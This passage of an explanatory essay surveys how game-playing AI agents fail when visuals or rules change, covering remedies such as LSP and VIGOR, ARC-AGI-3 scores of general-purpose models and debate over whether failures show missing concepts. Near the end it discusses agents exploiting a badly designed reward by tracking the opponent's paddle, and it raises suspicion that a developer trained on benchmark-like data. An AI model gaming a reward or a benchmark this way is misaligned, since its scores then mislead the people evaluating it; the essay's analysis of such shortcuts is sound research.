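In LSP-Env, LSP raised the average return under new visuals by up to 20 per cent. The researchers also trained agents on 200 levels of each of the five Procgen games and tested them on new levels. PPO with LSP outperformed ordinary PPO in all five games and RAD in four, though a method called CTRL was clearly ahead in Heist, a maze game. The researchers plot these results without listing the scores. They also report results from the best noise settings for each game, which probably makes LSP look better than a single fixed setting would. New Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so the gains may not all come from resistance to visual change.

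RL-ViGen, a collection of visual tests, includes tasks for a simulated robot arm. When the arm had to open a door under unfamiliar visuals, an agent trained with LSP scored about 20, compared with about 13 for the same agent without it. In a lifting task, the score of the agent trained without LSP peaked early under new visuals and then fell with further training, much as Farebrother and colleagues had found in Freeway. LSP substantially improved the lifting score.

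LSP adds its noise after the encoder, so its success suggests that the layers that select the action were tuned too closely to a narrow range of codes. This agrees with the CarRacing experiment, in which a simple transformation of the code let a controller drive on a road with an unfamiliar background. LSP's success doesn't prove this explanation, because the encoder and the later layers train together and the noise may have changed both.

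LSP's advantage shrank when all the colours were inverted, or when the background, the character and the surrounding figures changed at once. These changes moved the code in new directions. LSP's noise can also obscure information the agent needs. In Heist, noise along the main direction changed the agent's choices at least three times as much as in the other four games, which suggests that this direction carried information about the task as well as the scenery.

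### Steadier predictions for agents that plan

Park and colleagues designed VIGOR to stop a planning agent's visual errors from growing as it predicts further ahead. They added it to TD-MPC2, an existing planning agent, and changed its training in three ways:

1. The program splits each batch of training frames in half. It shifts the frames in one half by a few pixels. In the other half, it shifts the frames and also blends an unrelated picture into each.
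2. It converts the frames into codes and predicts the codes for the next few moments. It compares each prediction with the code of the real later frame, which it has only shifted.
3. It also makes both versions of the same frame, one only shifted and one with the added picture, and penalises any difference between their codes after scaling them to the same length.

The penalty in the second change is, for one step,

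‖d(z_t, a_t) − z′_{t+1}‖²,

where z_t is the code of the current frame, a_t is the action, d is the prediction model and z′_{t+1} is the code of the shifted next frame. If the program blends a photograph of a beach into a frame, the model must still predict the future it would have predicted without the beach.

VIGOR averaged 778 on the six control tasks, 3.4 per cent more than the next-best method, SRM, which alters images by masking parts of their frequency spectrum. VIGOR's average lead was much larger on four robot-arm tasks, where it scored 131.8, compared with 91.8 for SRM and 40.2 for ordinary TD-MPC2, but much of that lead comes from VIGOR's highest scores. Over the middle half of the results, VIGOR averaged 58.7 and SRM 50.5, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

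Removing parts of the method gives better evidence about the cause. On two of the robot-arm tasks, the agent kept 46 per cent of VIGOR's score without the penalty on predictions, but 88 per cent without the penalty on codes. On two of the control tasks, it kept 89 and 93 per cent, respectively. This supports the explanation that errors grow through the predictions, at least in the robot-arm tasks, where the visual changes are more severe.

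Heavier alteration sometimes lowered performance. When Park and colleagues blended pictures into every training frame and left out the small shifts, the score on the control tasks fell to 48 per cent of VIGOR's. The model apparently needs some nearly normal frames to learn how the task works.

VIGOR also raised the scores of a second planning agent, DreamerV3, from 635 to 768 on the control tasks and from 64 to 98 on the robot-arm tasks. Park and colleagues report that unfamiliar camera rotations remain difficult, and they leave it to future research to address changes in how the task itself works.

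### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they misread the image, giving them the objects directly should help. Blüml and colleagues tested this on their altered Atari games with several object-centric agents, all trained with PPO. Some agents received lists from OCAtari, a program that records the position, bounding box and type of each object in two successive frames. SCoBots, the decision-tree agents from the Pong experiments, also take a list of objects as input.

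Other agents received masked images. An object mask keeps the pixels that belong to objects and blacks out the background. A binary mask also removes the objects' colours and shows only where the objects are. The table compares agents given each mask with an ordinary pixel agent, averaging the middle half of the results.

| Game | Pixels | Object mask | Binary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ordinary | 391 | 216 | 259 |
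| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 4 | 99 | 256 |
| Boxing, ordinary | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Boxing, player red | −1 | 80 | 96 |
| Freeway, ordinary | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Frostbite, ordinary | 301 | 278 | 290 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks still | 9 | 11 | 4 |

In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red ruined the pixel agent's play but barely affected the agent with binary masks. The agent with object masks, which still received the colours, lost about half its score. The mask agents trained on 40 million frames and the pixel agent on 200 million, which may partly explain the mask agents' lower scores in ordinary Breakout.

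Removing colour from the input removed the first kind of failure, so colour caused it. That result was almost guaranteed, because an agent can't respond to colours it never receives. It shows that the agent could play well without colour, but not that an agent could learn to ignore colour by itself.

Masks did not help in the games where objects behaved differently. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, agents with either kind of mask never got across the road, so their failure evidently wasn't due to trouble recognising the cars.

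SCoBots' human-normalised score fell by about 20 per cent overall, the smallest drop of any agent in the study, and they lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games that people also played. Only a few of the changes to those 15 games are purely visual, so SCoBots must have coped with some changes in gameplay. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops in the object-centric agents' scores.

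Keeping most of a score also means less if the score was low. In ordinary Breakout, the two kinds of agent that worked from lists scored 38 and 21 points, both less than a tenth of the pixel agent's 391. With the cars stopped in Freeway, one of the two never crossed the road, while the other crossed 41 times, up from 30 in the ordinary game. Both started from information about objects, so the difference must come from how they used it.

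A list of objects also doesn't show which object matters, so SCoBots could still learn to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong. The Schema Network also received ready-made objects, but it had the further advantage of rules that applied everywhere on the screen.

The table sets out which changes each remedy helps with, according to these experiments.

| Remedy | Helps with | Does not repair |
|---|---|---|
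| More training levels | New levels from the same generator | Reliance on anything that is the same in every level, such as the coin's place |
| Moving the coin in some training levels | Coins in new places | Other cues that training never separates, such as colour and shape |
| Altered training images (RAD, SVEA) | New looks similar to the alterations | Very different visual changes; cues that stay together in every image |
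| LSP | New backgrounds, added figures, a new look for the character | Inverted colours or several changes at once, where it helps less |
| VIGOR | New colours, backgrounds and lighting for agents that plan | Unfamiliar camera rotations |
| Object lists and masks | Changes of colour | Most changes to how objects behave |

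## How general-purpose AI models handle unfamiliar games

A typical pixel agent starts with random weights and learns one game from millions of frames of play. General-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have had much broader training before they play a new game. Their developers first pretrain a large network on text and images, mostly by having it predict what comes next, and then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra on advances in both kinds of training.

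A general-purpose model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays, as an Atari agent's do in a zero-shot test. But the model can record what it has tried and use that record to choose its next move, whereas DQN uses only the last four frames. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns new games only in this way. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later.

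### Games without instructions

The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 and described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The screen is a 64×64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing changes until the player acts. No one tells the player the rules or the goal.

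The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to make every game unlike existing ones. Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is an easy introduction. *VISTA* (2026) explains that later levels keep the basic mechanics but add new objects, layouts or constraints.

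The foundation wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning rather than perception. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), models in the official test receive each frame as text, not as an image. They still have to work out which squares form an object, because they aren't given a list of objects.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model takes a, its score for the level is

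(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent.

A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

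(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47 per cent.

A score of 100 per cent is well above what an average person achieves. Ten people tried each game, but the human baseline for each level is roughly the median among only those who finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

At the launch in March, the best model scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private set, 55 hidden games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. GPT-5.5 did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* names one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identified what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

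GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another. In the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task. A harness sends the model each new frame, passes the chosen action back to the game and determines how much of the earlier play the model can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

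OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness can affect a model's score. In the official harness at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves were deleted once the record grew too long, so it had to work out the same game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger difference with Astra. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize had defended its single setup as the fairest way to compare companies' models. It now publishes both figures.

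The headline figures also come from different settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts. At "max", it scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. At "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at "none", so a better record of earlier play may explain much of the gap. ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's two features separately.

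Neither harness gives the model a strategy for a particular game, so Astra's results are more informative than some earlier ones. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, because the researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit it, but stayed at 0 on another game.

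### A written model of the game

ARC Prize's analysis includes some of Astra's notes. In a puzzle with parts that change length, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. In another game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Here "P" gives the player's position, and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. ARC Prize calls such notes a symbolic world model because they represent the game as named things with values and rules for changing them.

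In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. With two Claude models, the harness reached 99 per cent on the public games, although the team reran low-scoring games with the second model and kept the better result. The method resembles Vicarious's Schema Network, except that these models have to identify the objects themselves.

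Astra's notes are easier to interpret than a saliency map, but they too can only suggest what caused a move, not prove it. A direct test would change one entry in the notes, such as the player's position, and check whether the next move changed to match. Atrey and colleagues did a similar test with the score display in Amidar, but ARC Prize reports none for Astra. The adapter also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so the visible notes may explain only part of the near-perfect score.

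### Scores at the end of 2026

Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. The table combines the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with the Standard scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the later models.

| Model | Released or listed | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
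| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher best score. Less powerful models can also do well with enough supporting software. Frieder's system, which runs an open model on a single graphics card without internet access, scored 75.56 per cent on a public ARC Prize leaderboard.

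Readers can't tell from these scores how much the companies trained their models on similar games. The hidden games can't leak into training data as easily as the public ones, but a company could generate thousands of similar games and train on those. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier, non-interactive puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour numbering in its reasoning without being given it.

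The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 5, which scored 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, far more than any earlier model on ARC Prize's list. Anthropic didn't explain the gain. The Decoder considers targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible causes, and reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

### Marcus's response

Marcus argued in 2018 that game-playing agents lacked robust concepts and that deep learning needed to be combined with symbol manipulation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026), he called Astra impressive and said it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and uses symbolic world models, because he had campaigned for them for nearly a decade.

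He added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and called this "THE key question". He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was also disappointed by how little OpenAI had disclosed about how the model works, and he rejected OpenAI president Greg Brockman's suggestion that the company had reached artificial general intelligence. In a footnote, he described his whole assessment as very tentative.

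Astra's results also allow a less favourable reading of Marcus's argument. He was right that explicit rules and variables help a system cope with a new game, but he said deep learning needed to get them from elsewhere. A trained network seems to have learned to produce them without engineers building in a separate symbolic component.

The evidence somewhat favours this second reading but isn't conclusive. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research, not to a symbolic engine. However, the foundation notes that a model might use tools behind the company's interface without outsiders knowing. When Astra writes and runs a maze-solving program, it also combines a network with ordinary software, which is close to what Marcus recommended. Both readings depend on untested assumptions about how much the symbolic notes contribute.

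### Games with an altered look or altered rules

Answering Marcus's question about robustness requires experiments like HackAtari, which changes Atari games after agents have learned them. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to change only a video game's appearance while a general-purpose model plays it, though the closest experiments test parts of the problem.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to help train a separate agent that plays the game. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, while a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, rates the agent's past experience to decide what it should study most. The researchers altered only the images that the vision-language model received, drawing keys as lava and doors as boxes in one version and replacing every object with an abstract pattern in another. Both changes slowed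 the agent's learning and lowered its final success rate. The ratings evidently depended on objects looking like what they are, although a key drawn as lava would probably mislead a person too.

*Where It Breaks* (2026) tests whether a vision-language model can read a Pac-Man screen. After training on mazes of one size, the model transcribed 48.2 per cent of 531 maps without a mistake. Training on several sizes raised this to 75.5 per cent, and further training of its language layers raised it to 80.4 per cent. More varied training helped, as it did in CoinRun, but the model still made mistakes on about a fifth of the maps. The researchers note that they would need to test unfamiliar layouts to learn whether the model relies on shortcuts.

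The clearest numbers on rule changes come from an earlier experiment, *Simulation to Rules* (2025), which trained a vision-language model to predict the results of moves in FrozenLake, a grid game about crossing ice without falling into holes. The paper reports success rates of 94.2, 99.0, 76.1 and 59.2 per cent on four rules that were new to the model. The model struggled with a fifth rule that introduced entirely new behaviour. Some of the easier rules only reworded familiar ones, so the high scores partly measure how well the model handles new wording.

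In *GameReplica*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to play 25 web games and then write working copies of them without access to the rules. Every model reproduced the games' appearance better than their rules. Four models' overall scores fell by 33 to 63 per cent from the easiest to the hardest versions, while the strongest model's fell by less than 5 per cent. Copying a picture may be easier than discovering a rule, so the result doesn't mean these models would ignore a misleading picture while playing.

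General-purpose models can also play from images. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only the screen, but the game was unmodified, and people have described it in great detail online.

### The distance from Atari

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 by much larger models don't change the earlier findings about pixel agents, such as the A3C agent that collapses when a rectangle appears behind the ball. The test also omits the conditions that caused many of those failures. A model that receives the exact colour of every square as text doesn't have to find a ball against a decorated background. It also doesn't have to move a paddle in time, because the game waits for each move.

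Astra also differs from a pixel agent in so many ways that its success doesn't show what would fix the pixel agent's brittleness. It is far larger, has trained on text as well as images, keeps records and can reason before each move. Any of these differences might matter, and nobody has tested them by adding them to an Atari agent one at a time. Among the systems that have played ARC-AGI-3, StochasticGoose, a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, is the most like a pixel agent. It won an early preview contest with 12.58 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but its score isn't directly comparable with Astra's because they played different games.

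Astra was trained partly by reinforcement learning, yet it can work out the rules of a game it has never played. This weakens the generalisation from the Atari experiments that learning from reward by itself prevents a network from adapting to new games, though learning a single game from its score often does produce an agent that can't adapt.

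## Does failing a changed game show that a concept is missing?

The success of general-purpose models in new games doesn't settle what the Atari failures show, because those models are very different systems. Marcus's argument about the Atari agents comes down to three steps:

1. Anyone who has the concept of a paddle copes when the paddle moves a few pixels.
2. The agent doesn't cope.
3. So the agent doesn't have the concept of a paddle.

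The conclusion that the concept is missing follows if both premises are true. The premise that agents fail changed games is fairly secure in general, although Vicarious's scores for the raised paddle are incomplete. The premise that a player with the concept would cope is more doubtful, because the player also has to find the paddle on the changed screen and turn knowledge of the game into the right movement. An agent that fails could lack either of these abilities rather than the concept.

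As an invented example, suppose an agent is equally likely to have the concept or lack it. If agents without the concept fail the changed game 95 per cent of the time and agents with it fail 5 per cent of the time, a failure raises the chance that the concept is missing from 50 to 95 per cent. But if unfamiliar pictures make agents with the concept fail 60 per cent of the time, a failure raises that chance to only 61 per cent.

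The failures have four main explanations. The agent may lack the concept, it may be unable to interpret the changed image, its training may never have made clear which cue mattered, or the comparison with people may be unfair.

### The concept is missing

Lake, Ullman and colleagues argue more fully for Marcus's conclusion in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which Marcus cites. They hold that learning a concept means learning a model that can be used in new ways. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character can recognise other copies, break it into pen strokes and invent similar characters, without being taught each ability separately.

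Their example from games is Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting blocks of ice. DQN trained for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player with about two hours of practice. A later version eventually reached 83 per cent of the professional's score, but had reached only 46 per cent after 231 hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and then tried the game themselves. Within 20 minutes of practice, each had a session above 6,700 points, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. The trial was informal, and both players knew what result they hoped to find.

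Slow learning is weak evidence that a concept is missing, since a slow learner may end up with the same concept as a fast one. Lake and colleagues' list of new goals for Frostbite is better evidence. A person who can play the game can also try to get the lowest possible score, finish as close as possible to 300 points, or touch every ice block exactly once. DQN would need retraining for each goal.

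However, part of that limitation comes from how DQN is built. It has no input for a new goal, and its outputs estimate only the usual score. Choosing the action with the lowest output wouldn't reliably produce a low score either, because each estimate is for an agent that plays as well as possible afterwards. A network could therefore contain a good model of Frostbite and still fail this test.

Lake and colleagues also wrote that changing the colour or appearance of objects would have "devastating consequences" for DQN's performance. They didn't report testing this, but later experiments with recoloured games supported the prediction. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues suggest that deep RL of this kind can learn many games because it makes no assumptions about how a game is structured, but that this also hinders transfer between them. If they are right, nothing leads an agent trained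 with the paddle at one height to treat a paddle at another height as the same thing.

### The agent can't read the picture

An agent that fails a changed game might still know how to play but be unable to recognise the situation it is in. The best evidence for this is that Gamrian and Goldberg's agent, which failed when a rectangle was drawn on the screen, recovered when another network translated the frames back into ordinary Breakout.

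A defender of Marcus could reply that glasses work for any scene, whereas Gamrian and Goldberg had to train a new translator for each altered game. Recognising new examples is also the first ability on Lake and colleagues' list, so someone who recognises a ball only against a plain background has at best part of the concept. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it concedes that the failure is narrower than Marcus suggested, because the agent kept its ability to play and lost only its ability to use the picture.

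Perception problems can't explain every failure. When A3C received labels for the objects in Vicarious's Breakout, its average score with the raised paddle improved but remained low. Blüml and colleagues note that symbolic Pong agents, which receive the ball's position as a number, rely on the opponent's position just as pixel agents do.

### Training never settled which cue mattered

In ordinary Pong, an agent can follow the ball or the opponent's paddle and win either way. Breakout has a similar ambiguity. The paddle never leaves its row during training, so "move the paddle under the ball" and "move the object in this row under the ball" produce the same actions. The reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the rule a person would choose. On this explanation, the agent learned one of several rules that work in the original game, and the researchers then changed the game so that its rule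 no longer worked.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes a similar case in image recognition. Many networks classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, while people said it was a cat. Robert Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures in which shape, but no longer texture, identified the object. These networks classified the picture as a cat. Networks of this kind could learn to use shape, but their usual training had never required it.

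Delfosse and colleagues did something comparable in Pong with SCoBots, agents that work from lists of objects. A person can delete any relation from a SCoBot's input, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. Removing the opponent's position forced the agent to use the ball, and it then coped with an invisible opponent.

The retrained network and the edited SCoBot show that such systems can learn the right cue, but not that the original agents had learned it. Firestone points out that a person who speaks only English fails to understand Mandarin because the knowledge really is missing. That person could still learn Mandarin. The repair in Pong also required a person to decide which cue to delete.

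This explanation mostly agrees with Marcus's conclusion about the original agent and describes how the agent's limitation arose. But it conflicts with the stronger claim that deep RL cannot learn such concepts.

### People arrive with years of experience

One reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that people and DQN are not really solving the same task, because people have spent years on similar problems while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this restated their own point that people never start from scratch. A machine meant to learn as people do, they argued, must also bring knowledge to a new task.

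Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that disguised the game's contents but kept its structure, its reward and the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew that the arrow keys controlled the game but were not told the goal. The table gives averages.

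| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 | 20.2 |
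| All these visual cues removed | about 20 | about 40 |

Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did with plain blocks. When all the cues were removed, players took about eleven times as long to finish, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish this version only by memorising it, which is what critics often suspect Atari agents of doing.

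Changes to the controls and to gravity had a smaller effect. Players took close to 3 minutes when the arrow keys worked in reverse, and about as long when the researchers turned the whole game on its side.

To check that the disguised versions weren't simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a deep RL agent on similar versions of a smaller game. They used an agent designed to seek out unfamiliar situations because ordinary A3C came nowhere near finishing. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds did not significantly change how long the agent took to learn. Making every platform and ladder look different nearly doubled the time. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional filters, which produce similar outputs for similar patterns. The average for each version comes from only five successful training runs, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

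The experiment partly supports the complaint of unfairness. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. The disguise roughly halved people's advantage, but the agent needed about 600 times as many actions even then. People could still draw on other knowledge, such as how falling works and what the arrow keys usually do.

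Dubey's experiment also tested how quickly people learn a new game, whereas the Atari agents had already mastered a game before researchers changed it. People in Blüml and colleagues' study did practise before the change and mostly kept their skill, but they could still rely on familiar objects and ideas.

Experience is also hard to count. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that a baby's ten minutes with a new toy should count as many examples, not one. If vision takes in ten to twelve images per second, the baby sees 6,000 to 7,200 images in that time. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner suggests a fair total might be tens of thousands.

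Differences in experience between agents and people can explain why an agent lacks a concept, but they don't show that the agent has it. People probably knew what a wall was before they played Breakout, so their success is poor evidence that the game alone teaches the concept.

### Performance and competence

Firestone mainly argues that researchers should distinguish a system's competence, or what it knows, from its performance, or what it does in a particular test. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

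A better test can change or confirm the conclusion drawn from a failure. Babies look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they know that objects fall, even though they drop their toys. They may drop them only because they can't control their hands well. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of speech, so researchers tried to teach sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the difference between chimpanzees and humans remained even when speech wasn't required.

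Firestone proposes three ways to make tests of people and machines fairer:

- **Give machines human limits.** When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of image classifiers, the adversarial changes needed to fool them also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.
- **Give people machine limits.** Classifiers label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, but they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from similar labels agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
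- **Fit the task to each.** A test may need different pictures for people and machines in order to measure the same ability in both.

The second proposal suggests an easy improvement to the Atari comparisons. Researchers could score people on only their first few seconds in the new version, because people can learn during the test and an agent with fixed weights can't. This limit would probably make little difference for the drawn rectangle but more for a paddle at an unfamiliar height.

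Some failures can't be blamed on unfair testing. Firestone describes nine image networks that learned to judge whether one shape was inside another but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still failed after a million. Unequal limits don't explain this gap, because the pictures were simple and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from.

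Buckner is more critical of the human side of these comparisons. He calls the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation", and he names Marcus's article and Lake and colleagues' paper as prominent sources of the criticisms he rejects. He warns against words like "real" and "genuine", which let a critic raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Marcus uses such a word when he denies that the Atari system "genuinely learned" a robust concept of wall.

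People also take shortcuts. Dubey and colleagues' smallest game contained a princess and several hidden rewards. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward as they did.

Buckner gives the example of Fallout 4, in which players found that they could gain experience points by building and dismantling copper statues for twelve hours at a time. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game. An agent that wins at Pong by watching the opponent's paddle may likewise be exploiting a badly designed task. But a Fallout player can go back to ordinary play if the designers remove the exploit, while most of the Pong agents lost badly when the opponent stopped moving. It is fair to criticize those agents for having no other strategy, and this criticism doesn't depend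 on an inflated view of people.

Buckner defends neural networks against complaints about how much data they need, adversarial images, opacity and the exploitation of rewards, but he deliberately sets aside their failure to transfer what they learn to radically different tasks. His replies also don't explain why an agent would fail after a much smaller change, such as a raised paddle.

### What having a concept should require

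Marcus treats a concept as something an agent either has or lacks. Deciding which is true then requires a rule about how much change a player must handle, and any such rule is partly a choice. The people in Dubey's study knew what keys and ladders were, but they struggled once the pictures no longer helped. A standard that allowed no failures would imply that these people lacked the concepts too.

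Asking what range of changes an agent can handle is more useful than asking whether it lacks a concept. Researchers can measure skill as the agent's margin over random play, then calculate what share of that margin the agent keeps after each change.

Random play scores 1.7 points, so Gamrian and Goldberg's agent kept (3 − 1.7) / (302 − 1.7), or 0.4 per cent, of its advantage over random play when the rectangle appeared. In Pong, where random play scores −20.7, DQN kept 14 per cent of its advantage against the stationary opponent and IMPALA kept 90 per cent. These figures are approximate because they use random-play scores from the unmodified games. The figure for Vicarious's raised paddle can't be calculated because A3C's score in the unmodified game is missing.

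Researchers could raise the paddle by one, two, four and eight pixels and plot the results for agents and people. They could then replace "the agent has no concept of a paddle" with a testable claim, such as "the agent loses most of its skill when the paddle moves by more than two pixels".

Training on a wide range of variations isn't enough by itself, because an agent that has practised with the paddle at twenty heights may have learned just twenty sets of habits. The fairest test uses changes beyond those in training, as Marcus's older experiment with odd and even numbers did. Some of the changes should require a different move, because a player who understands what a paddle does can work out a new response as well as ignore a distraction. Lake and colleagues' new goals would test this best, if the agent has some way of receiving them.

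### Results that would tell the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different results for the raised paddle, the drawn rectangle and the stationary Pong opponent.

| Explanation | Raised paddle | Drawn rectangle | Stationary opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is missing | Practice at several heights helps only at those heights | The network tracks the ball, but the agent still moves wrongly | Practice against a stationary opponent doesn't help against an invisible one |
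| The agent can't read the picture | The network loses track of the ball or paddle | Familiar-looking frames restore the agent's play | Exact positions restore the agent's play |
| Training left the cue open | Practice at several heights also helps at new ones | The paddle moves towards the rectangle | The paddle moves to the opponent's height until training separates the two cues |
| The comparison is unfair | People trained only on a disguised version also fail | The same | The same |

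In the rectangle test, the agent's play recovered when it was given familiar-looking frames, so the best explanation is that it misread the picture. Its training may have caused this. In ordinary Breakout, the ball is usually the only thing in the empty part of the screen, so the network may have learned to treat anything there as the ball. Researchers could test this by drawing the rectangle in different places and checking whether the paddle moves towards it.

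In Pong, SCoBots relied on the opponent even though they had exact positions, which counts against a failure of perception and in favour of an open cue. To test pixel agents, researchers could place the opponent at random heights while the ball approaches and fit the formula

y = αb + βe + c,

where y is the height to which the agent moves its paddle, b is the height at which the ball arrives, e is the opponent's height and c is a constant. An agent that follows the ball would have α near 1 and β near 0, while one that follows the opponent would have the reverse. Researchers could then train the agent with a stationary opponent and test it with an invisible one. Success would suggest that the agent had learned to use the ball. Failure would suggest that it had only learned to handle one more situation.

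The raised paddle is the hardest case to interpret. If the paddle rises by four pixels and the ball falls at 45 degrees, an agent that plays as if nothing had changed will be four pixels off horizontally when the ball arrives. A wide enough paddle would still hit many of these balls, so if A3C's score collapsed, poor timing is probably not the only reason.

Researchers could learn more by looking inside the network. They would first find a simple formula that calculates the horizontal positions of the ball and paddle from the network's internal values in ordinary play, then check whether it still works when the paddle is higher. If the formula stops working, the network probably either no longer tracks the objects or represents them differently. If it still works but the agent misses, the problem is how the network uses the positions, which would support Marcus more directly than the score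 does.

To test the complaint of unfairness, researchers would need people who have mastered a game without help from familiar objects. They could disguise Pong so that nothing in it resembles a ball or a bat, let people practise until they win reliably, and then stop the opponent from moving. If these players also followed the opponent and kept losing, the agents' mistake would look like a normal result of limited experience. If they switched to following the ball within a few points, limited experience would not fully explain the agents' failure.
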